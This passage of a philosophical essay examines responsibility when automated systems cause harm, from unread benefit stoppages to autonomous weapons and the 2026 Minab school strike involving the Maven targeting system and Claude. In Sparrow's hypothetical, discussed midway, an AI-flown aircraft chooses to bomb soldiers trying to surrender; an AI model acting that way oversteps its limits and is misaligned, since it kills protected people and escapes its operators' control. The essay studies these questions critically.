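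The official cannot offer the excuse that Parfit's torturers might offer, that no single act makes a perceptible difference. Of the 180 benefit stoppages he signs unread each day, 171 are correct and nine each wrongly take away a person's income. He does not know which nine, so each unread signature carries a one in twenty chance of doing serious harm. Over 220 working days, he can expect to sign about 1,980 wrongful stoppages.

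Parfit's argument applies better to people further from the decision, such as the dozens who labelled old cases so that the program could learn from them. Perhaps no single label changed the decision about Ruth. Parfit and Kutz could both say that the labellers acted wrongly together, if they knew what the labels were for and how often the program would fail. Gardner would need to find some causal contribution, though it could be small. The labellers probably knew very little, and if so, they are excused even under Lepora and Goodin's low threshold.

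### Whether a machine's victim is wronged or unlucky

Alrawashdeh's doubt about whether a computer's errors wrong anyone still applies to the second premise. *Autonomised harming* (Eggert 2023) examines this doubt for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where an algorithm decides whether to harm and whom. Normally one person violates another's right by breaching a duty. A self-driving car has no duties, so it is unclear how a pedestrian it kills can be the victim of a rights violation. The natural answer is that the designers or users breached their duties, but Eggert worries that some machines may act so independently that nobody's breach of duty explains the harm.

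Eggert considers three responses. First, we could call the pedestrian unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. Eggert finds this inadequate because most people harmed by such machines had a right not to be harmed, and victims of bad luck have weaker claims to compensation. Second, we could follow Judith Thomson, who held that rights can be violated without any responsible agent. Jeff McMahan objected that this would place even a falling boulder or a charging tiger under a moral constraint. Third, we could build machines to behave as if they had duties. Eggert replies that they would still lack moral receptiveness, the ability to notice what is morally at stake, reason about it, and care about getting it right. She thinks people's interest in having a morally receptive decision-maker may be decisive in criminal sentencing but has no weight in sorting recycling.

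Deciding benefits claims seems closer to sentencing than to recycling, but Ruth's case is simpler than the pedestrian's. The official had a duty to consider her claim and signed without doing so. He and the office both wronged her, whether or not a program can wrong anyone. If a manager tells her that "the system" stopped her money, that is agency laundering, because it presents the office's decision as a technical result.

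A careful clerk who misread Ruth's payslip would have cost her the same amount of money. But he would have looked at her case, and she could ask him what he saw in it. The two losses therefore differ morally because of what the people did. If the official had read her file and made the same mistake as the program, she would be in much the same position as with the clerk. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* lists among Eggert's later topics how to justify a right against automated decision-making, which would give Ruth a complaint even if a machine that never erred had read her file.

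The hardest problem for Eggert is how to weigh reducing harm against the value of putting wrongs right. In the benefits office, that could mean comparing 16 victims who know whom to blame with nine who do not. Preferring the outcome with 16 victims for that reason would be perverse. But the office does not have to choose, since it can keep the program, name the person who decided, and repay the money quickly.

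### The version that survives

The first premise needs a further condition, because foreseeing that a machine will wrong some people does not by itself make the delegator share in those wrongs. He shares the blame for errors of a kind he could foresee if he could also have prevented or corrected them without undue burden, and did not. Such a delegator is usually a main wrongdoer, since the machine is not to blame. "Complicity" better describes the role of people around him, such as his manager and the colleague at the next desk.

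What counts as reasonable is open to dispute. Hiring nine more officials to read the remaining 180 files would save nine people a day from losing an income, one for each official's daily wage. The manager may not have the money. But she could write to people before she stops their benefits, keep paying them while they appeal, or send the official the 20 files about which the program is least certain. If she does none of this, the comparison with the clerks is no defence of the errors she could have avoided.

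The official's share of the blame depends largely on whether he has spoken up. If he told the manager he could not read 200 files and she ordered him to sign anyway, most of the blame is hers, but he bears more of it if he said nothing. By signing, he also recorded that someone considered Ruth's claim, and an appeal tribunal may believe it.

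## Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap

Much of the philosophical argument about responsibility gaps concerns autonomous weapons, which attack without anyone approving the particular target. Where an official signs every decision to stop someone's benefits, the claimant can find out who signed, but there is no equivalent signature for the people an autonomous weapon kills.

### Which steps the weapon takes over

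Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without direct human authorisation. Any strike requires searching an area, detecting an object, identifying it and deciding to attack it. With an ordinary guided missile, people do all of this, and the missile only steers itself to the target they chose. An autonomous weapon also identifies the target and decides to attack it.

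*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes LOCAAS, an autonomous, turbine-powered munition that the US Air Force was then developing. It was meant to search 33 square miles for targets such as missile systems and armoured vehicles, identify them with laser radar, choose one of three warhead settings and attack. People would still have decided whether to launch it, where to send it and what kinds of target it should look for.

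Some weapons have operated with little human control for decades. In *Τι είναι τα «δολοφονικά ρομπότ»* (2026), an interview in the Greek newspaper To Vima, the philosopher Vincent Müller mentions warships whose defences detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. The crew have no time to approve each shot and can at most cancel one if they notice a technical error. This seems unobjectionable, since the target is a missile and the alternative is to let it hit the ship. Ramos, who led a platoon of American Rangers in Afghanistan, also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He would keep them out of close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

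Armies also use artificial intelligence to propose targets that a person then approves. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Sparrow, warns in its introduction that such human oversight is often minimal.

### Machines that go on learning

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because exploding is not part of how people expect a candle to work.

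No manual can specify what a machine will do after it has learned from experience. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, that he implemented it correctly, and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a toy robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

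Matthias traces this loss of control through the history of programming. In a conventional program, the programmer wrote every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that learns by trial and error while it works has to make some errors to improve, so its maker must allow them. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the maker or the operator for such errors. But he thinks society cannot do without these machines, so moral practice and the law will have to deal with the gap. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

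As with Tom's lifting robot, nobody foresaw the robot dog's gallop, but its maker could expect a collision sooner or later. Matthias replies that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run close to their best performance, does not rule out errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. This dismisses statistics too quickly, because a careful manufacturer would check the error rate before deciding whether to sell the machine. Matthias concedes that a maker who failed to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling it.

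### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow's conclusion about weapons is more drastic. He imagines a military aircraft, flown by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are clearly trying to surrender. It has identified them correctly. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it bombs them to frighten the soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when there is no human pilot.

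He considers the programmers first. They would be to blame if they had been negligent, but if they warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

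The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts the same rule for existing weapons but thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. People expect a smart weapon to be more accurate than a shell, so its autonomy cannot simply mean that it is less predictable. Orders influence what the weapon does but do not determine it, and the less they determine, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the weapon's choices.

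The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Its owners could restrain or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would oblige us to compensate it if we had punished it by mistake. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person. We would then have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

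Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes enough of his own decisions that his commander does not fully control him, but the child does not understand enough to deserve punishment. If an army ruled that the commanding officer is always responsible for what the machine does, it would punish officers for things they could not control.

Sparrow's conclusion that nobody should use such weapons also requires the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He sees this as the least respect we owe an enemy, since killing people without anyone answering for it treats them as vermin. Their families are also entitled to know who killed them and why. Accidents will always leave a few deaths unexplained, but Sparrow finds a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible as objectionable as an anti-personnel mine. In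 *Robots and respect* (2016), however, he argues that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings.

Sparrow expects the obvious remedy, requiring a person to approve every attack, to work only for a time. Air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, enemies can jam the radio link to the operator, and once one country stops requiring human approval, its rivals will have a strong reason to do the same.

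The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is his claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is not true even of people, since a client who pays a hitman is still responsible for the death. Sparrow could answer that the client wanted the victim dead, whereas the officer did not want anyone to bomb prisoners. But then the officer's excuse depends on her aims and precautions, not on the aircraft's autonomy alone.

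### What a commander controls

Oimann (2023) sorts the replies to the gap argument by their positions on whether there is a gap, whether it is new and whether people can close it. Johannes Himmelreich rejects the argument because he thinks Sparrow's premise about the commander is false.

Himmelreich (2019) focuses on what the commander controls and sets aside what she knows. Roughly, she controls an outcome if, in relevantly similar situations, it would happen when she gives an order and would not happen when she doesn't. The outcome need not be the one she ordered. She must also have had a real choice, so she must have been able to keep the weapon on the ground without putting people at risk in the same way.

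The officer in Sparrow's story could have prevented the surrendering soldiers' deaths by not sending the aircraft. It is harder to show that she could bring their deaths about. Suppose the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers on one mission in fifty. Sending it does not reliably lead to a massacre, and she seems to control only whether the soldiers face that danger. That may be enough control to make her answerable. A man who fires into a crowd with his eyes shut does not control whom he hits, and nobody thinks this excuses him. But he has no good reason to shoot, while the officer may have had a good reason to send the aircraft. On Himmelreich's argument, she is therefore answerable for the bombing, but the argument does not yet show that she deserves blame for it.

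Ramos's own experience supports Himmelreich up to a point. His platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in August 2009 when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners reported the same. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that it was his decision and responsibility, although he had no control over what his men believed they saw. But unlike the officer in Sparrow's story, who approved only a mission, Ramos approved that particular attack.

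*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) explains that accidents with autonomous weapons fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people involved had no relevant intent or knowledge. The article responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares such accidents with human mistakes and expects the machines to be more accurate than people. The comparison is fair as a matter of law, since a soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a gunman has usually committed no war crime either, but it doesn't settle who is morally to blame.

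### A tolerable risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject two of Sparrow's premises. They deny that the machine's partial autonomy excuses those who deploy it, and that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death in war.

Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. Kony wanted those killings, so Simpson and Müller add a milder case, in which someone lets a learner drive a car alone. The learner is nearly competent, but this does not excuse the person who gave him the keys. They accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. When two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in England in 1993, their parents had presumably not foreseen it, and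 perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But those parents, unlike Kony, had not armed their sons or sent them out to fight.

Simpson and Müller's second point comes from engineering. If a bridge collapses because a driver took a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if it collapses after rain expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. A drug company may owe compensation to the few patients who hallucinate because of its malaria pills, and still have been right to sell them.

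By the same reasoning, an army might permissibly use a robot that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the civilian's death. Simpson and Müller require that the robot put enemy civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

One objection is that the civilians never agreed to this risk and gain nothing from it, while the soldiers who stay at home become safer. Simpson and Müller reply that a dam also exposes the villagers below it to a new danger, but leaves them better off if floods would have been more likely to drown them. They illustrate the difference with an example partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises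 it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. This reduces the expected deaths to 11, but makes the million less safe for everyone else's benefit. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and cuts it to 1 in a million for the other half. About 10 people will die, and although the benefits are unequal, nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think robots that meet their conditions would be like the second policy.

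It is uncertain whether robots would endanger civilians less than human soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects that they would, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. The comparison also assumes that the war would happen with or without robots. A government that risks none of its own soldiers might start wars it would otherwise avoid, and civilians would then have been safer without the robots.

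Sparrow's case also differs from that of a robot that hits a civilian by mistake, because his aircraft correctly identified the surrendering soldiers and chose to kill them. Simpson and Müller would therefore presumably treat the officer and her superiors like the adults who arm children. Their tolerance level is meant for simpler machines that pursue fixed aims and sometimes fail. Their argument is persuasive for those machines, and it shows why Matthias was wrong to dismiss statistics.

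### No gap, or four of them

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a practice that people can adapt to new kinds of agent. For example, investigators can demand an explanation of the aircraft's decision, and engineers can correct the aircraft or withdraw it from service, without first settling whether it can suffer. Tigard therefore rejects Sparrow's premise that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous systems cause no gap. But correcting an aircraft offers little to the families of the men it bombed. Tigard's proposal is also open to Johnson's objection that such measures draw attention away from the people behind the machine.

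Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps. In their view, Matthias described the culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed. They add a gap in moral accountability, when the people involved cannot explain their own part in what happened; a gap in public accountability, when officials cannot explain to citizens what happened; and a gap in active responsibility, when those who design and use a system do not take up their duty to prevent harm. Since these gaps have different causes, closing one may leave the others open.

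Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can accept all of Sparrow's claims about the programmer, the officer and the machine, but they reject his assumption that a single kind of responsibility is at stake. If a court convicted the officer, the families would have someone to blame but might still never learn why the aircraft attacked. Sparrow himself says they are owed both. Good records would help explain the attack, though *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing a traceable decision with one that somebody answers for.

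### Nobody to blame, or many people

Sparrow's argument seems to contradict the complicity objection. He argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for the bombing, while the objection implies that many can: the officer who sent the aircraft, the ministry that bought it, the engineers who built it and the inspectors who approved it. Both arguments usually start by assuming that the machine is blameless. But Sparrow would not treat the officer like the man with the poisoned syringe, because she does not control the aircraft the way the man controls the nurse.

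The two arguments are partly about different decisions. Sparrow asks who is responsible for the decision to bomb these soldiers, while the complicity objection concerns the earlier decision to let the aircraft make such choices. That objection holds only for errors that people could foresee and reasonably prevent. If the aircraft had ignored white flags in two exercises and the officer in charge of the exercises had told nobody, he would be at fault, and so would anyone who read the results and approved the aircraft anyway. But if years of honest testing had revealed no such problem, and the commander had sent the aircraft where she had no reason to expect a surrender, there might be nobody to blame.

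Sparrow's conclusion also gives us a reason to blame someone. If it is wrong to use a weapon when nobody can answer for its killings, then a person who knows this and uses it anyway does wrong, and those who help her are accomplices. She can hardly defend herself by pointing to a gap that she knowingly created. (Danaher's argument for welcoming some gaps does not help her either, because killing men who have surrendered is not a tragic choice.)

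Some philosophers prefer to divide responsibility among the people involved. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command already provides a way to do this. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, connects the issue with collective moral responsibility. He would prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop but might accept some that a person supervises, under strict conditions. The danger is that each person's share of the responsibility may come to look negligible. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a "moral buffer" between people and what their weapons do, and a long chain of command could easily increase it.

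Identifying who is responsible for a harm can still leave a larger wrong unaddressed. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz objects that discussions of responsible military AI concentrate on legal compliance, although "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people affected by violence as human beings rather than data points. She also wants us to ask whether our current actions will lead to a more violent future. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she had argued that ethics is disappearing from warfare as militaries become able to inflict violence at machine speed.

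Schwarz's criticism is mainly of legal compliance, but it also applies to the search for a culprit. A court could convict the officer, and the air force could send up an identical aircraft the next day. But her question would be of little use to the court, and the soldiers' families would still want a trial.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November.

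The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a legally binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire.

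The United States was among the countries that opposed a mandate to negotiate such a ban. In earlier rounds, American delegates had argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and preferred a non-binding code of conduct. Because the convention works by consensus, a few states can block what most others want.

The conference agreed to give a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing.

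The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Both prohibitions would cover Sparrow's aircraft, while a warship could probably keep its missile defences.

Simpson and Müller defend some of these weapons but also think that governments have a duty to regulate them. They argue that if a government fails to set how reliable its weapons must be, it is itself to blame for killings that proper standards would have prevented. A government can set such standards for its own forces without waiting two years for the experts in Geneva.

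## The Minab school strike and final human approval

In Sparrow's story, nobody approved the attack on the surrendering soldiers. The American military says its officers always make the final decision about what to strike, even when software helps them find and rank targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The planners of that day's attacks were using artificial intelligence, but if they followed their own procedures, one of them approved this target.

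### A school on an old naval base

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stands on land that once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The strike came at about 10.45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the television station KEYT.

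How the school became a target is less certain, because nearly all the information comes from anonymous officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. They said intelligence analysts noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database, which continued to classify the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New York Times reported in June that the targeting officials had also relied on seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is a little puzzling, since an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch.

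The officials also said that no specialist in preventing civilian harm had reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The rules did not require such a review, but the officials thought one could have reduced the danger to civilians. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by about 90 per cent. The team at Central Command, which oversaw the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one.

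Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to NDTV, the mission said the Americans had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's findings do not bind any court.

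### What the software did

Central Command plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir Technologies built under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets planners arrange an attack by clicking and dragging. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons.

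Maven contains Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, and accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times article, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

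Nobody has established that Claude or any other program selected the school. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the site was entered into Maven with its wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day. The school may therefore have come from an old list, and the software may only have ranked it. The planners wanted to cripple the Guard's navy at once, so any competent ranking would have placed a naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz high.

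Early in the inquiry, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. By September, according to Bloomberg, investigators had concluded that over-reliance on artificial intelligence contributed to it. These accounts are compatible, because relying too much on a program is a human error. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

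Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on Maven to check the intelligence, while Palantir expected the staff to check it. The captains near the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake when they assumed that the cruiser's crew knew something they did not. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for signs in the intelligence that a target should be ruled out, so such a check was evidently possible, though Palantir may never have promised one.

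### A report held back

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. According to KEYT, investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports. An official later said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed more study. President Trump, who had earlier suggested Iran was responsible, said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

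In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru, relaying an article in The Atlantic, noted that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike. The Pentagon had released nothing by early December.

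A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect, since the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in December.

This silence differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, which would remain even after a full inquiry. Here an inquiry has reportedly learned a good deal, and the people who could explain the findings to the families in Minab have chosen not to. They owe that explanation even if nobody is guilty of a crime.

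### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds on average. Critics take this pace as a sign that human review had become a formality. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of artificial intelligence, warns that human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp".

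But 86 seconds is the average interval between strikes across the whole force, so it does not measure how long anyone spent on the school. If ten teams had shared the work equally and reviewed every target that day, each would have had a little over 14 minutes per target. A hundred teams would have had 2 hours and 24 minutes. The Pentagon has not said how many teams there were. The staff had also prepared targets before the war began, so a team might have studied one for a week before it was hit in the first minute.

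The average does rule out a single commander carefully reviewing every target as the day went on, because even without sleep he would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Anyone who approved the whole list must have done it beforehand or trusted other people's work. Small error rates also matter with this many targets. If one file in a hundred was wrong, the first day would have included ten mistaken strikes.

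Officials gave Bloomberg better evidence of haste, saying that the administration ordered an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, thinks haste is harder to excuse when a country hits planned targets in a war it chose to start. A pilot under fire may have seconds to decide, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the school had to be on the first day's target list.

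At a workshop in June, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, raised a different worry about speed: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" A faster process can free time for harder checks or produce more targets. By 6 April the Americans had reportedly struck 13,000 targets, about 340 a day, so they seem to have used at least some of the time they saved to strike more.

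### Twenty seconds for each name

Journalists have gathered more direct testimony about individual target reviews in the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army let them treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

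The Israeli army denied this, saying that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify or predict who was a militant, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides may be describing the same software, since a database that scores people can work as a list of targets if the analysts stop checking. The dispute is largely about what the analysts did, and neither the army's rules nor the accounts of six anonymous officers are enough to establish that for all of them.

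If the officers' account is accurate, a Lavender reviewer resembles the official who signed unread files in the benefits office. The reviewer knows roughly how often the machine is wrong and approves its choices anyway, even though an error means someone's death. The reviewers at Central Command are harder to judge. Their software seems to have passed on an error from an old record, and nobody has reported that they knew of any error rate. They had a better excuse for not questioning this target, but some of them had apparently convinced themselves that they could rely on the program to flag doubtful targets.

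### Whether a human decision settles the matter

In June, when asked about the school, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike terrible and said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He added that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had followed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision".

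The Next Web objects that Amodei could not know whether the military obeyed the principle if he did not know how it had used Claude. Amodei could reply that he knew the procedure without knowing the details of this strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes Admiral Cooper's public statement that humans decide what to attack and when. That reply is fair, but it establishes only that somebody had to approve the school as a target, not how they did so.

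Suppose an officer did approve the strike. Her approval would address Sparrow's worry, because there would be someone to ask about this particular attack, but it alone would not make her blameworthy. Her records described the target as a naval facility, and Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt this. Her ignorance is a good excuse unless she ought to have asked for more information. The officials in "Computers Don't Argue" could have asked for a date, and she could likewise have asked when the photographs were taken and whether anyone had compared them with newer ones. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison.

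If she had too many files to ask that about each, whoever gave her the files is more at fault. An approval counts as meaningful human control only if the person has the understanding, time and power to refuse, and other people usually decide how much of each she has. On the officials' account, the administration set the deadline and Hegseth removed most of the staff whose job was to notice schools. Both decisions were recent and deliberate, and the people who made them could have reversed them by postponing doubtful targets. They seem more to blame than the analysts who noticed the changes in 2019, although those analysts might have made sure that somebody read their remarks.

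All this would be true if the planners had worked with paper maps. Amodei's defence is right in one respect, because the Minab strike is poor evidence that machines have taken over the decision to kill. But human approval does not make the software morally irrelevant, though people use the defence as if it did. A program that quickly produces finished-looking recommendations affects how many targets people approve and how carefully they check each one. Its makers can share responsibility for those effects even if the program decides nothing.

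### Two prohibitions and a blacklisting

Amodei was speaking for a company that the Pentagon had already tried to blacklist. The American military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the strike on Minab. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

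Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon nevertheless used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

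The government argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is the work the department's suppliers do. His description goes well beyond the two prohibitions in the court's opinion and is hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven. Thayer (2026) makes the government's argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that supplies a critical system and then reserves control over its lawful military uses.

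This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government that fights a war badly but cannot remove Anthropic's directors. Still, a supplier has an ordinary reason not to sell its product for a task it thinks the product is unfit for. In court, Anthropic objected mainly to the punishment. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic accused the government of penalising it for its public statements on safety and of stretching a law meant for hostile foreign actors. Anthropic also said that it had received no hearing before the designation.

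Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as retaliation for protected speech and found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority relied on Anthropic's ability, at least in theory, to change the model through updates, and on occasions when Claude had refused tasks. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), and the upheld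 designation remains in force.

### What a contract can exclude

Neither side's preferred contract would have prevented the strike on the school. Anthropic's terms forbade autonomous attacks, but by Amodei's account this attack was not autonomous. The Pentagon's clause would have allowed any lawful use, and the planners presumably thought they were lawfully attacking a naval base. The parties were arguing about which decisions people must make, but the problem at Minab was what the people making those decisions knew.

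A prohibition can keep a supplier from taking part in the uses it forbids if the customer obeys it, but it does little to distance the supplier from the uses it still allows. A company that considered its customer's plans and forbade two of them can hardly say that it never thought about the others. Those others included targeting, and any supplier of a targeting system can foresee that it will sometimes help people hit the wrong place.

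Human approval also does not absolve the supplier. On Gardner's account, someone who contributes to a wrong through another person's decision is an accomplice to it. The officer's approval may therefore be the reason to call Anthropic or Palantir an accomplice rather than a main wrongdoer. If the officer made an honest mistake, the main wrongdoer may be the institution that rushed her and gave her a false record, but a supplier can be complicit in the institution's wrong too.

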